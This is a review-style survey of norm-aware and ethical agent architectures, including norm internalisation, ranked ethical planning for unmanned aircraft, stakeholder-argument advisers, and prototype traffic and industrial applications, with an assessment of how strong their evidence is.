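Andrighetto and colleagues extended EMIL-A to EMIL-I-A, an "internaliser" that can stop calculating whether to comply. They list five factors that favour internalisation:

- The norm is consistent with the agent's other beliefs, goals and norms.
- Compliance turns out to have a benefit of its own, as when someone who gives up smoking starts to enjoy food more.
- The norm helps in situations that leave little time to think.
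- The agent saves effort by no longer repeating the same calculation.
- The norm is highly salient.

EMIL-I-A uses only the last two. It internalises a norm once the norm's salience passes a threshold and the cost-benefit calculation has given the same result a certain number of times. After months of deciding to stop at every red light, for example, a driver no longer thinks about the fine. The agent continues to track salience and starts calculating again if salience falls far enough.

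In the simulation, 100 agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The norm was to cooperate. Ten agents were educators, which knew the norm from the start and sent messages about it. The other 90 were internalisers and "strategic" agents, in varying proportions. The strategic agents knew nothing about norms and learned which action gave the highest payoff. Any agent could punish a defector, which reduced its own payoff by 1 and the defector's by 4. Before internalising the norm, an internaliser cooperated only if it estimated the chance of punishment to be above 30%.

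In one test, punishment became impossible after step 600. Cooperation remained stable in societies with many agents that could internalise the norm, but broke down sooner where there were few. Agents that calculated but couldn't internalise defected once the perceived chance of punishment dropped below 30%. Societies with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments, so both sides lost less. The results are averages of 25 runs.

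Internalisation took about 600 steps, so most internalisers had only just finished when punishment stopped. If punishment had stopped much earlier, they would presumably still have been calculating and would have defected too.

A later version of EMIL-I-A ran in a simulated market where 50 agents could share web services. One norm was to share always, and another was to share only if the service would be of high quality. As supply and demand changed, the agents dropped one internalised norm and took up the other. They recognised the norms only if some agents knew them at the start, but five such agents were enough. The proportion of successful transactions rose with the number of internalisers. However, the internalisers were compared with self-interested learners that were easy to outperform, because they always used others' services, never offered their own and never punished anyone.

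### What human socialisation adds

People acquire norms in a richer way than these agents do. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe four degrees of internalisation. At first, a person obeys only to gain rewards or avoid sanctions. Next, pride and shame partly replace outside control. Then the person accepts the value behind the rule, as when someone exercises because health matters to them. Finally, the rule becomes part of who they are.

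By this standard, BOID reaches only the second degree. It stores obligations separately from desires, and nothing moves from one component to the other, however long the agent is subject to a norm. The separation lets the agent violate obligations, which BOID's designers regard as autonomy. Deci and Ryan consider people more autonomous when they have made a norm their own. An architecture could represent this by moving an obligation into the desires once it became salient enough.

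BOID also lacks several things that matter in human development:

- Reasons. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked children whether a man should steal medicine to save his wife. Younger children tended to mention the police, while some older ones appealed to the value of life. BOID has no such principles behind its rankings.
- Development. In Jean Piaget's account, children form new concepts when experience doesn't fit their old ones. BOID's obligations stay as the designer wrote them.
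- Emotions and group membership. People feel shame and pride, and they take on the norms of groups they identify with.
- Interpretation. A fine and a robbery both leave someone with less money, but only the fine is a sign that a norm exists.

EMIL-A and its successor, EMIL-I-A, provide part of this. Their agents learn norms from others, and their salience weights treat a punishment that comes with a statement of the norm differently from one that only inflicts harm. An EMIL-I-A agent can also comply without expecting a sanction. However, it reaches that point by repeating a cost-benefit calculation until it stops calculating, which is closer to forming a habit than to accepting a value. A driver who no longer thinks about the fine may still see nothing wrong with running a red light. Punishment also promotes internalisation in EMIL-I-A, whereas in Deci and Ryan's research, sanctions and rewards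 tend to weaken people's own motivation. The revised BOID* accounts better for reasons, because it links obligations to purposes.

Emotions have received less attention. Andrighetto and colleagues left them out in 2010, and *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (2024) still lists emotional and ethical dynamics as opportunities for future research. Some designers have instead aimed for simpler agents. *Norms in social simulation* presents an architecture that is light enough for simulations with many agents and is also meant to capture how norms affect thinking.

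How much this matters depends on the agent's purpose. A simulation of how people respond to a smoking ban may give wrong predictions if its agents can't feel shame or identify with a group. The station robot doesn't need to learn norms the way a child does, and its operator would probably rather be able to switch a norm off than have it become part of the robot's identity.

### False, harmful and outdated norms

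An agent that infers norms can infer one that doesn't exist. After eight diners, the restaurant agent had as much evidence for a dessert norm as for a tipping norm. EMIL-A requires an explicit message, which rules out many such coincidences but also makes the agent easier to mislead. If one passenger tells the robot that it must carry an umbrella, and most people happen to have one that day, the robot acquires a false norm. Its own compliance then adds 0.99 to the norm's salience at each step, more than the 0.66 subtracted for each unpunished violation the robot sees. Asking several unrelated people would be a useful check, but a coordinated group could still defeat it. Neuroscience News' *AI’s Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* describes an experiment in which small committed groups tipped whole populations of language models towards a new naming convention.

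The norm may also be real but harmful. Suppose the station's staff ignore passengers who don't speak the local language, and tell the robot it must do the same. EMIL-A's recognition module would accept this norm, because it tests only whether people state the norm and follow it. Compliance isn't good evidence of approval either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Modeling Commons' *Social Norms (Emperor's Dilemma)* simulates people who comply with a norm they privately reject, and even enforce it on others. EMIL-A can't distinguish this false enforcement from sincere support, so the enforcement raises the norm's salience. The adoption step is the natural place to stop a harmful norm. An agent that adopts norms only for cooperative reasons could reject the staff's norm because it doesn't share the norm's purpose, but an agent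 that wants to avoid the staff's disapproval would adopt it.

An agent can keep a norm after the reason for it has gone. In an early version of the recognition module, salience could only rise, so old norms increasingly interfered with the agent's decisions. Letting salience fall helps only if somebody breaks the norm. If every agent in a group has internalised it, each sees the others comply, salience stays high and nobody finds out that violations no longer bring punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a society of only internalisers would not be the best one, because a society needs some strategic or calculating agents whose violations prompt the others to reconsider. A designer who doesn't want to rely on rule-breakers could instead have the agent accept an announcement that the norm has ended, or regularly recheck the evidence for each internalised norm without counting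 its own compliance as evidence.

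## How is ethical reasoning added to norm-aware agents?

Designers add ethical reasoning by giving an agent explicit moral principles or values and a procedure for judging its plans against them. Most of the agents so far rank norms by numbers with no reasons attached, although BOID* links obligations to purposes. A moral principle gives the agent a reason to rank one norm above another, or to reject a harmful norm learned from a group. It can also guide the agent when every available plan breaks some norm.

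People expect a pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft, when necessary to save a life. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent that can make similar exceptions while controlling an unmanned aircraft.

### Choosing the least bad plan

The agent's four general concerns, from most to least serious, are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The designer turns these into concrete concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left might hit someone on the ground but is harmless in the air. Each concrete concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation.

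To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which they have different numbers of violations. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical, even if it has more at lower ranks.

In the main example, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The agent has three routes:

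| Route | Risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself, hitting the runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damaging itself, hitting a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft | 4 |

Only the route straight ahead has a risk of rank 4, so it is the worst. Turning right has a risk of rank 3 and turning left doesn't, so the aircraft turns left.

When the worst violations of two plans have the same rank, the agent compares their lower-ranked violations. In a second example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with people (violations of ranks 5 and 2), in a field with power lines (4, 3, 2 and 1) or on an empty road (4 and 2). The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one with a violation of rank 5. The other two tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the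 road.

Dennis and colleagues built this into Ethan, an extension of the BDI language Gwendolen. The agent uses ethical reasoning only as a fallback:

1. It looks for a usable plan in its library. Designers have already checked these plans against the Rules of the Air.
2. If it has no plan, or has tried them all without success, it sends its goal and the relevant concerns to a separate planner.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.
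4. The agent carries out the most ethical plan. If that fails, it tries the next.

In a third example, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then produces three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), and returning to base risks a collision in the air (rank 4). An emergency landing risks the same collision and also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and flying too low (rank 2). The agent turns left, but the intruder matches the turn, so the agent returns to base.

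A later version of the ordering, given in Dennis's talk slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), breaks ties differently. It sets aside the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of the rest. If these are equally bad, it prefers the plan with fewer violations in total. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. The original ordering prefers A because A violates nothing of rank 3, but the later one prefers B because B has two violations instead of three.

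### What did the verification prove?

Dennis and colleagues checked the intruder example with AJPF, the tool that exhaustively tests Gwendolen agents. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. They then proved four properties of this form:

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

B means "the agent believes", and L is a list of concerns at least as serious as φ. The property holds if the agent selects a plan that violates φ only when it believes every untried plan violates something in L. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

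These four properties don't prove that the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent attempts an emergency landing before returning to base. That is the wrong order, but all four properties still hold because returning to base also risks a collision of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can prove that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

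The journal article that followed, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, limits the result to the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis's slides list three ways of varying the aircraft examples:

- Give the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns.
- Fix the plans and their consequences, but vary which plans are available. The aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.
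- Fix the plans and consequences, but vary whether each plan succeeds.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes another assumption behind the proofs, that normal operation is ethical by default because designers have tested or verified it. The proofs also assume that the planner labels its plans correctly. In the prototype, Dennis and colleagues used hand-written stand-ins for the planner. They also assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, the contexts' rankings may not show which of two concerns is more serious.

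### Separate governors

An ethical governor is a component that checks an agent's proposed actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed one for military unmanned aircraft. It blocks any plan it classes as unethical. Blocking plans doesn't help when every plan is unethical, so Dennis and colleagues put their governor inside the agent and had it choose the least unethical plan.

Other governors remain separate from the agent but do more than veto its actions. Winfield and colleagues proposed a "consequence engine" that simulates the outcome of each candidate action, then filters the actions by safety and ethical rules. This works well for physical dangers, but a simulation of moving bodies can't show whether an action invades someone's privacy.

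For this reason, a later design divides the work among several BDI agents. Dennis's slides show a version with an execution agent, an arbiter, and separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. The execution agent asks for advice about an action, and each reasoner suggests what to do and gives its grounds, such as a utility score. The arbiter selects one suggestion, either by the highest score or by rules about what is obligatory and forbidden, and the execution agent carries it out.

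Suppose a patient in a care home wants to walk to the bathroom alone at night. A safety reasoner suggests calling a nurse and gives that action a score of 8, while an autonomy reasoner suggests letting the patient go and gives that a 6. An arbiter that picks the highest-scoring action calls the nurse. The designer can replace one reasoner without changing the others or the programming language. But if each reasoner submits only its highest-scoring action, the arbiter's options never include a compromise, such as having the robot walk beside the patient.

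### Separating values, moral rules and ethical principles

Ethan has a single ranking of concerns. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead divide an agent's ethics into parts:

- Values, such as generosity, with a description of the actions that support each one. Giving to a poor agent supports generosity.
- Moral rules, which label actions or values as good or bad in certain situations, such as "being honest with a liar is quite good".
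- Ethical principles, which determine whether an action is right, given what is possible, what the agent desires and what its moral rules favour.
- An order of preference among the principles.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Benjamin Constant, a killer asks an agent where his intended victim is hiding. The agent has moral rules to prevent murder and not to lie, and it wants to avoid trouble with the killer. It considers three principles. The first recommends any possible action that a moral rule or desire favours, and the second rejects any action that a moral rule forbids. The third is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with a bad side effect if the action is not bad in itself, the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and the reason for acting is serious enough.

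| Action | Favoured by a rule or desire | Forbidden by no rule | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent's highest-ranked principle is double effect, which eliminates lying. Its next principle, avoiding what a rule forbids, eliminates telling the truth, so the agent refuses to answer. The killer has threatened to kill the agent if it doesn't cooperate, but the example leaves out this consequence of refusing.

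Because the parts are separate, an agent can also judge others by substituting their beliefs, rules or principles for its own. Cointe and colleagues demonstrate this with a program about Robin Hood, whose principles favour giving to Paul, the only agent he believes is poor. When Little John gives to Peter instead, Robin judges him unethical. But the two disagree about who is poor. If Robin uses Little John's beliefs, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he judges the same gift ethical.

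The model evaluates actions one at a time and has no degrees of rightness, so it can't measure how far an action falls short. In related work, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier used the process in BDI agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' values. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021), judging agents gave feedback to learning agents in a simulated electricity network. The learning agents adapted to the judges' rules, even when those rules changed.

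### Balancing values

None of these orderings lets a large gain in one value make up for a small loss in another. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, designed BDI agents that can make such trade-offs. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The agent chooses the plan that minimises:

Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

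Here sal(v, g) is how relevant value v is to goal g, and S(v) is the value's level after the plan. Squaring the gap gives neglected values more weight, so a gap of 80 counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 20. A value that has reached its target does not count.

In the example, a care robot orders a meal for an elderly person. It considers the person's desire for the meal, health, wealth and sustainability, which have levels of 110, 50, 80 and 20. All four targets are 100, and all four values are equally relevant. The table gives the effects of each meal and the total that the formula produces:

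| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

The effects of the local pizza are averages, because the robot walks to the shop in good weather and drives in bad.

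Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot chooses the local pizza, but the frozen meal is best by their formula. It beats the local pizza on health, wealth and sustainability, and desire is already above its target. The published levels may be in the wrong order. If they are correct, the program did not minimise the published formula.

The solver took about 0.23 seconds, but Cranefield and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. The agent also can't acquire new plans while running, because the method turns the plan library into constraints in advance.

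### The Jiminy adviser

The designs so far use one set of values or principles for each decision. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) instead describes an adviser that combines the norms of several stakeholders. A software "avatar" represents each stakeholder and contributes arguments. If the stakeholders agree that an action is ethical, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the adviser works out which arguments can be accepted together.

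In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert the parents and leave the police out of it |
| B | Law | This is illegal, so alert the police |
| C | Manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy, so don't alert the police |
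| D | Teenager | The law's rule doesn't apply to medical use |
| E | Background knowledge | Observation shows that the use is recreational |

E defeats D. B conflicts with both A and C, which leaves two sets of compatible arguments, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. Without E, D would defeat B and the home would not call the police, so a fact would settle the dispute without any ranking of values.

With E, the adviser compares the values behind the two sets. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers, and health. Under the "democratic" principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The law's set contains legality, which outranks every value in the other set, so the home alerts the police.

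The "elitist" principle ranks the two sets equally here. Under this principle, one set is at least as good as another if every value in the first ranks at least as high as some value in the second. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other. The decision to call the police therefore depends on how the adviser compares sets as well as how it ranks values.

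The adviser can explain its decision by listing the arguments against it and what defeated each one. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Jiminy tries combining the stakeholders' norms and ranks the stakeholders themselves only as a last resort. In the smart home, for example, the manufacturer also has a norm to obey the law. Combined with the legal duty to report illegal behaviour, this gives the manufacturer a reason to alert the police.

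### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that plans with several moral theories at once when actions have uncertain results. The algorithm uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which judges a decision by how defensible it would look from each of its possible outcomes. The paper applies the algorithm to deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

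*Formal Raising* (2026) applies ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, whereas Dennis and colleagues verified how a finished agent selects its plans. Designers can set the order of priority, and the method explains how it resolves conflicts.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that existing governors typically cover single agents or small teams. Its risk measure adds a term for each agent, each pair of agents and the whole system, so it could detect a danger that arises only when two agents, each harmless alone, act together. The paper also describes GRACE, a recent architecture that combines learned risk assessment with symbolic reasoning about obligations and keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of goals.

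### Can a ranking handle trade-offs?

Ethan's ranking records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how likely or how severe the violation is. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person therefore outweighs the certain destruction of the runway lights. Hitting one person also counts the same as hitting ten, because each violates the concern about people once.

But a ranking is easy to explain and check, which matters to Dennis and colleagues because they want evidence for certifying aircraft. The planner could leave out negligible risks, but someone would then have to decide what counts as negligible. Cranefield and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of gains and harms, but a large enough gain in wealth and sustainability could justify damaging the person's health. A designer could prevent this by banning the most serious harms outright, as Tummala and Inclezan did.

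### Who chooses the ranking?

People choose the agent's principles, and they can make mistakes. The general ranking in Dennis and colleagues' paper treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the brake example reverses the two, which doesn't change the result there. A mistake in the printed program would change what the agent does. The program ranks damaging the agent's own aircraft 4 and hitting the manned aircraft 1, so under the paper's definition the agent would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

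One reply is that an explicit ranking at least lets other people find such errors. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply values and priorities for each kind of system, and suggest that users could rank the values themselves where little is at stake. If the family in the smart home put autonomy first, the democratic principle would favour not calling the police.

Stakeholder approval doesn't guarantee good behaviour, however. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire. Its designers valued being safe at 10 and leaving the house at −1, which seems reasonable. But the home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Leaving the house was a bad effect and the means to safety, so the doctrine apparently ruled out evacuation. A proof that the home obeyed its theory would not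 have revealed the problem. Dennis therefore recommends also checking overriding safety requirements and testing scenarios in which people know the right answer.

### What if the agent's beliefs are wrong?

Suppose the aircraft with failed brakes doesn't detect the member of staff on its right. The planner labels the right turn only with damage to the aircraft (rank 1). Turning left still risks harms of ranks 1 and 2, so the agent turns right, towards the person. It has chosen the most ethical plan according to its beliefs, and the proof remains valid.

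The proof is still useful because it narrows the search for faults. If the aircraft makes a bad choice, investigators can concentrate on the sensors, the planner's labels and the ranking. Engineers can also estimate the remaining risks. Dennis describes a test in which a robot tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. Researchers proved that the person stays safe if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. They then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely the person was to fall.

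### What if the stakeholders disagree?

Jiminy can resolve some disagreements through facts or by combining norms, but others depend on which values matter most. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of values in their example and suggest that the stakeholders may need to argue about the ranking too. The stakeholders might also disagree about how to rank values, which could leave the dispute unresolved.

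The order in which stakeholders submit their norms can also be unfair. If the manufacturer and the legal authorities go first, the family can write its norms to defeat theirs. Liao and colleagues propose studying this problem with social choice theory, which analyses how groups combine individual preferences. Having everyone submit their norms at the same time would reduce the family's advantage, but the family would still know some of the other norms because laws are public.

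## How well have norm-aware architectures worked in simulations and applications?

Norm-aware agents have worked mainly in test programs built by their own designers. In a few cases, people outside the design teams judged the results. None of the designs described so far has been documented in routine use. The table sorts the evidence into five levels.

| Level | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
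| Worked example | The definitions give a result for a particular case | BOID* |
| Running prototype | A program carries out the design | ν-BDI, which has no published running times |
| Simulation study | Someone measures the results, usually against a simpler agent | EMIL-A, the Pac-Man supervisor, the penalty planner |
| Trial with people or equipment | People or machines outside the program take part | PAVE, in part, since thirty people rated excerpts from its runs |
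| Routine operation | Someone relies on the system for everyday work | None |

### GeoSense

GeoSense is a game that teams of people normally play outdoors with GPS phones. A virtual truck carries radioactive waste across a real park, and "pursuers" search for it by taking readings, which rise from 0 to 100 as a pursuer gets closer to the truck. A coordinator can tell a pursuer where to take the next reading by placing a virtual coin on the map.

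*A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, 2013) connected N-2APL agents to this game. The agents couldn't read the rules in the game server's code, so the researchers rewrote the rules as norms in 2OPL, a language for programming organisations. One norm obliges a pursuer to take a reading at a new coin within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. Another bans the truck from certain areas, with a penalty of 500 points. When a norm's condition becomes true, the 2OPL program writes an instance of the norm into a shared store of facts, and the agent bound by the norm receives a notification.

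The truck agent has three priorities, in this order:

1. Reach square (2, 2) within two minutes.
2. Avoid losing 500 points.
3. Drop some of its waste within one minute.

The agent will cross a forbidden area if it can't reach the square any other way, but not just to drop waste. In this running program, the first implementation of N-2APL, the agent can therefore violate a norm deliberately.

Dybalova and colleagues do not report scores, violation counts or a comparison with a truck that always obeys. All the players were software agents, although the long-term aim was games with mixed teams of people and agents, so GeoSense remains a running prototype.

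*Programming norm-aware multi-agent systems with group norms*, a later poster by Dybalova, adds obligations that bind several agents together. For example, the pursuers must surround a coin on four sides or lose points. An agent that is solely to blame for a failure receives the maximum penalty, but if no agent did its part, each receives only the minimum. This weakens an agent's reason to do its part when it expects the others to fail. The poster describes plans to connect the agents to AtomicOrchid, a disaster-response game, but includes no results.

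### A yogurt-filling plant

The laboratory plant in Yan and colleagues' NPL(s) study, myJoghurt, fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow, which depends on the type of liquid and on how much residue has built up in the valve. If the estimate is wrong, the bottle gets too much or too little liquid.

A norm obliges the agent in charge of each filling station to fill every bottle to within a given range. After each bottle, this agent updates its record of how well the valve agent has performed. The response to a poor record becomes more severe as violations accumulate:

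- If the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, it has to adjust its estimate of the flow.
- After three violations in a row, the valve has to clean itself.
- After five in a row, the agent that manages the whole plant stops sending orders to the station and asks for a person to repair it.

These sanctions are meant to correct the cause of a mistake. The valve agent fills a bottle badly by accident, not because it has decided that doing so is worth the penalty. The study therefore illustrates how agents can detect and respond to violations, but not how they decide whether to commit one. It also assumes that agents always carry out the sanctions they are told to apply.

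Yan and colleagues released their program but published no figures on how accurately it fills bottles. They left a trial on the real plant to future work, so their program is also a running prototype. A trial would need a baseline, such as an ordinary control program that recalibrates the valve after every error. Without one, even a large improvement might come entirely from the recalibration rather than the norms.

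### The junction agent

Several groups have tried to make driverless cars follow traffic law. In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher wrote the 14 junction rules in the UK Highway Code in temporal logic, then translated them into BDI plans. Rule 170, for example, becomes an instruction to watch for other road users until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, then enter the junction.

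The code leaves drivers to judge what counts as a safe gap. Alves and colleagues represent a safe gap with a single symbol, which they also use for other situations that require extra care. The agent can reason correctly with this symbol, but another part of the car has to determine whether the gap is safe.

In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), the same researchers used Gwendolen to implement three of the 14 rules. The car moves on a small grid, which the article describes as 9 × 9, although the coordinates cover only nine cells. The researchers proved 18 properties of a design model and 12 of the program itself. One of the 12 is that the car never enters the junction while it believes a road user is at the position it is watching. Each proof about the program took 6 to 10 seconds.

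The proofs about the program cover one car and one arrangement of three other road users. The agent doesn't control speed or steering, and the researchers note that model checking scales poorly as the grid grows. They didn't compare the agent with any other system, and it can't choose to break a rule. The agent is a running prototype with unusually good evidence that its program does what the designers intended.

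### Overtaking in Queensland

Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. The logic suits these rules because they have many exceptions. For example, Rule 141 forbids drivers to overtake on the left unless they are on a multi-lane road and it is safe, or the vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023).

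To check a manoeuvre, the program first determines which basic facts are true, such as whether the car has a clear view of approaching traffic. A reasoner then applies the rules to these facts. In one example, the result was that the car must not overtake a long vehicle, because the facts did not include a clear view. When that fact was added, overtaking was permitted.

The researchers tested the program on 40 manoeuvres from a driving simulator. The manoeuvres covered eight scenarios, each with two clear cases and three borderline ones. If the safe distance was 10 metres, for example, a car might leave 9 or 11 metres in a borderline case and 1 or 20 in a clear one. Six ordinary drivers and four driving instructors watched a video of each manoeuvre and judged whether it was legal and, if not, why.

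| Manoeuvres | Number | Agreement with the program on legality | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 16 | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline | 24 | About 59% | About 59% |

Across all 40 manoeuvres, people agreed with the program on legality about 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because no court or other authority decided the correct answers. Bhuiyan and colleagues plausibly attribute the low figure for borderline cases to real ambiguity, but they don't report how often the participants agreed with one another. The program is doing as well as a person could if two drivers also agree only 84% of the time on clear cases, but it is making mistakes if drivers nearly always agree.

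This trial involved people, so it provides stronger evidence than the other traffic projects. But the participants judged recordings, and the program checked manoeuvres without driving a car or running in real time. The researchers left a test in an automated vehicle to future work.

### A car that can choose to break the rules

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, enable a car to violate the Highway Code deliberately. They write the Code's rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into Prolog. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) applies the same method to the junction rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) also uses Prolog and represents the rules as combinations of beliefs, intentions and context.

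Sartor and Wyner's car starts with a number of points, much like those on a driving licence. It decides as follows:

1. It checks whether the law obliges it to do something that it would rather not do, such as stop at a junction.
2. It looks up the penalty for a violation and checks whether it has enough points left to pay.
3. If it does, it may break the rule. It then deducts the penalty and becomes less willing to take risks.

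Suppose the car starts with 12 points, loses 3 for each violation, and has an initial willingness to take risks of 0.8. After successive violations, its willingness falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0, when it has no points left. The car also obeys the rules whenever it sees a road user it might hit.

Cameras report violations to a "validator", which acts like a police officer or judge. The validator considers the car's reasons and decides whether to excuse the violation. For example, a car that runs a red light to make room for an ambulance should go unpunished.

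The printed program doesn't match this description. It deducts the points when the car decides to break the rule, before a camera has detected anything or the validator has considered an excuse. The car that makes room for the ambulance therefore loses as many points as one whose passenger is late for lunch. The exception to the stop rule also applies to any car with any justification, including being in a hurry.

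Sartor and Wyner describe the decision mechanism as a proof of concept, and they are still adding the treatment of violations to the current version. The car runs in two simulators, NetLogo and CARLA, but they have not yet measured its performance. Still, the prototype addresses the choice between obeying and violating norms more directly than the other traffic projects do.

### Social simulation

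Most modellers who simulate human societies use agents much simpler than norm-aware ones, though norm-aware agents might seem a natural fit because people often break rules and a mistake in a simulation harms nobody. In *BDI agents in social simulations* (2016), a survey, Adam and Gaudou start from the observation that agents in simulations are usually too simple and argue for wider use of BDI agents, but they give no percentages.

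Some modellers prefer simple agents on principle. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended keeping models simple because a surprising result is useful only if researchers can understand what produced it. Adam and Gaudou also identify practical obstacles to BDI agents:

- Data. Statistics on age or income are easy to collect, but a BDI model needs to know what people believe and want. Researchers may have to interview them or observe them in virtual reality.
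- Computing time. Developers who used BDI agents to control characters in the video game *Unreal Tournament* found that performance suffered as the number of agents increased.
- Learning. Standard BDI agents don't learn from experience.

Adam and Gaudou judge that BDI agents can reason well about norms that exist from the start but are less suited to simulating how informal norms emerge. EMIL-A, which can recognise new norms, is an exception.

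The right architecture depends on the research question. In 1995, Conte and Castelfranchi studied whether a norm could reduce aggression among agents competing for food. They wanted to know how the norm affected the group, so they didn't need agents that deliberated about it. They chose very simple agents that could do little more than move, eat and attack. Agents that respected a "finders, keepers" norm attacked far less often than agents that attacked anyone no stronger than themselves. A later project by Staller and Petta needed a BDI component because it examined how shame leads people to obey norms and how contempt leads them to punish violators.

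None of the policy studies in the survey clearly depends on agents that weigh obeying a norm against breaking it. The closest is probably MAELIA, a model for comparing policies on water use. Its developers interviewed farmers about how they choose crops, because farming largely determines how much water people use in the area. Adam and Gaudou cite it as the kind of model in which norms are essential, but they don't describe farmers deciding whether to break a water restriction. Another project used BDI agents to find where police officers should stand during an evacuation, which doesn't require the agents to reason about norms.

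A model of compliance could help a policymaker estimate how many farmers would ignore an irrigation ban, but it would need data on what farmers think of the ban, what fine they expect and how often they think inspectors visit. If the modeller has to guess these inputs, simulating the farmers' reasoning in detail adds little to the prediction.

### Systems in routine operation

There seems to be no published example of a norm-aware agent that deliberately violates norms in routine operation. The nearest practical applications leave the decision whether to comply to someone else. The contract model of Oren and colleagues and Governatori's work on business processes determine whether a party has complied, without requiring that party to reason about norms. Access-control software goes further and refuses any request the user has no permission to make, which is regimentation.

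Plain BDI systems came closer to everyday use much earlier. By 1995, OASIS, an air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, was receiving live radar data at Sydney airport and running in parallel with the existing system for evaluation. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and deciding the landing order. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once.

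Rao and Georgeff also list applications of related BDI software in space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications, business processes and air-combat simulation, although they don't say which were in daily use. In the combat simulation, replacing rules written in Fortran with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

That result gave users a clear reason to adopt BDI agents, but no comparable result exists for norm-aware agents. Winikoff and colleagues' method makes norms easier to change, but they didn't measure how much time this saves.

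### Why has uptake been limited?

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that norms take a lot of work to write. Five Queensland overtaking rules required 38 basic facts, and the researchers had to write queries by hand to check whether each was true. Phrases such as "can safely overtake" needed several queries and further calculations. The junction project had implemented only three of its 14 rules by 2021. These cases show that encoding norms is slow, but they do not show that anyone abandoned a norm-aware system for this reason.

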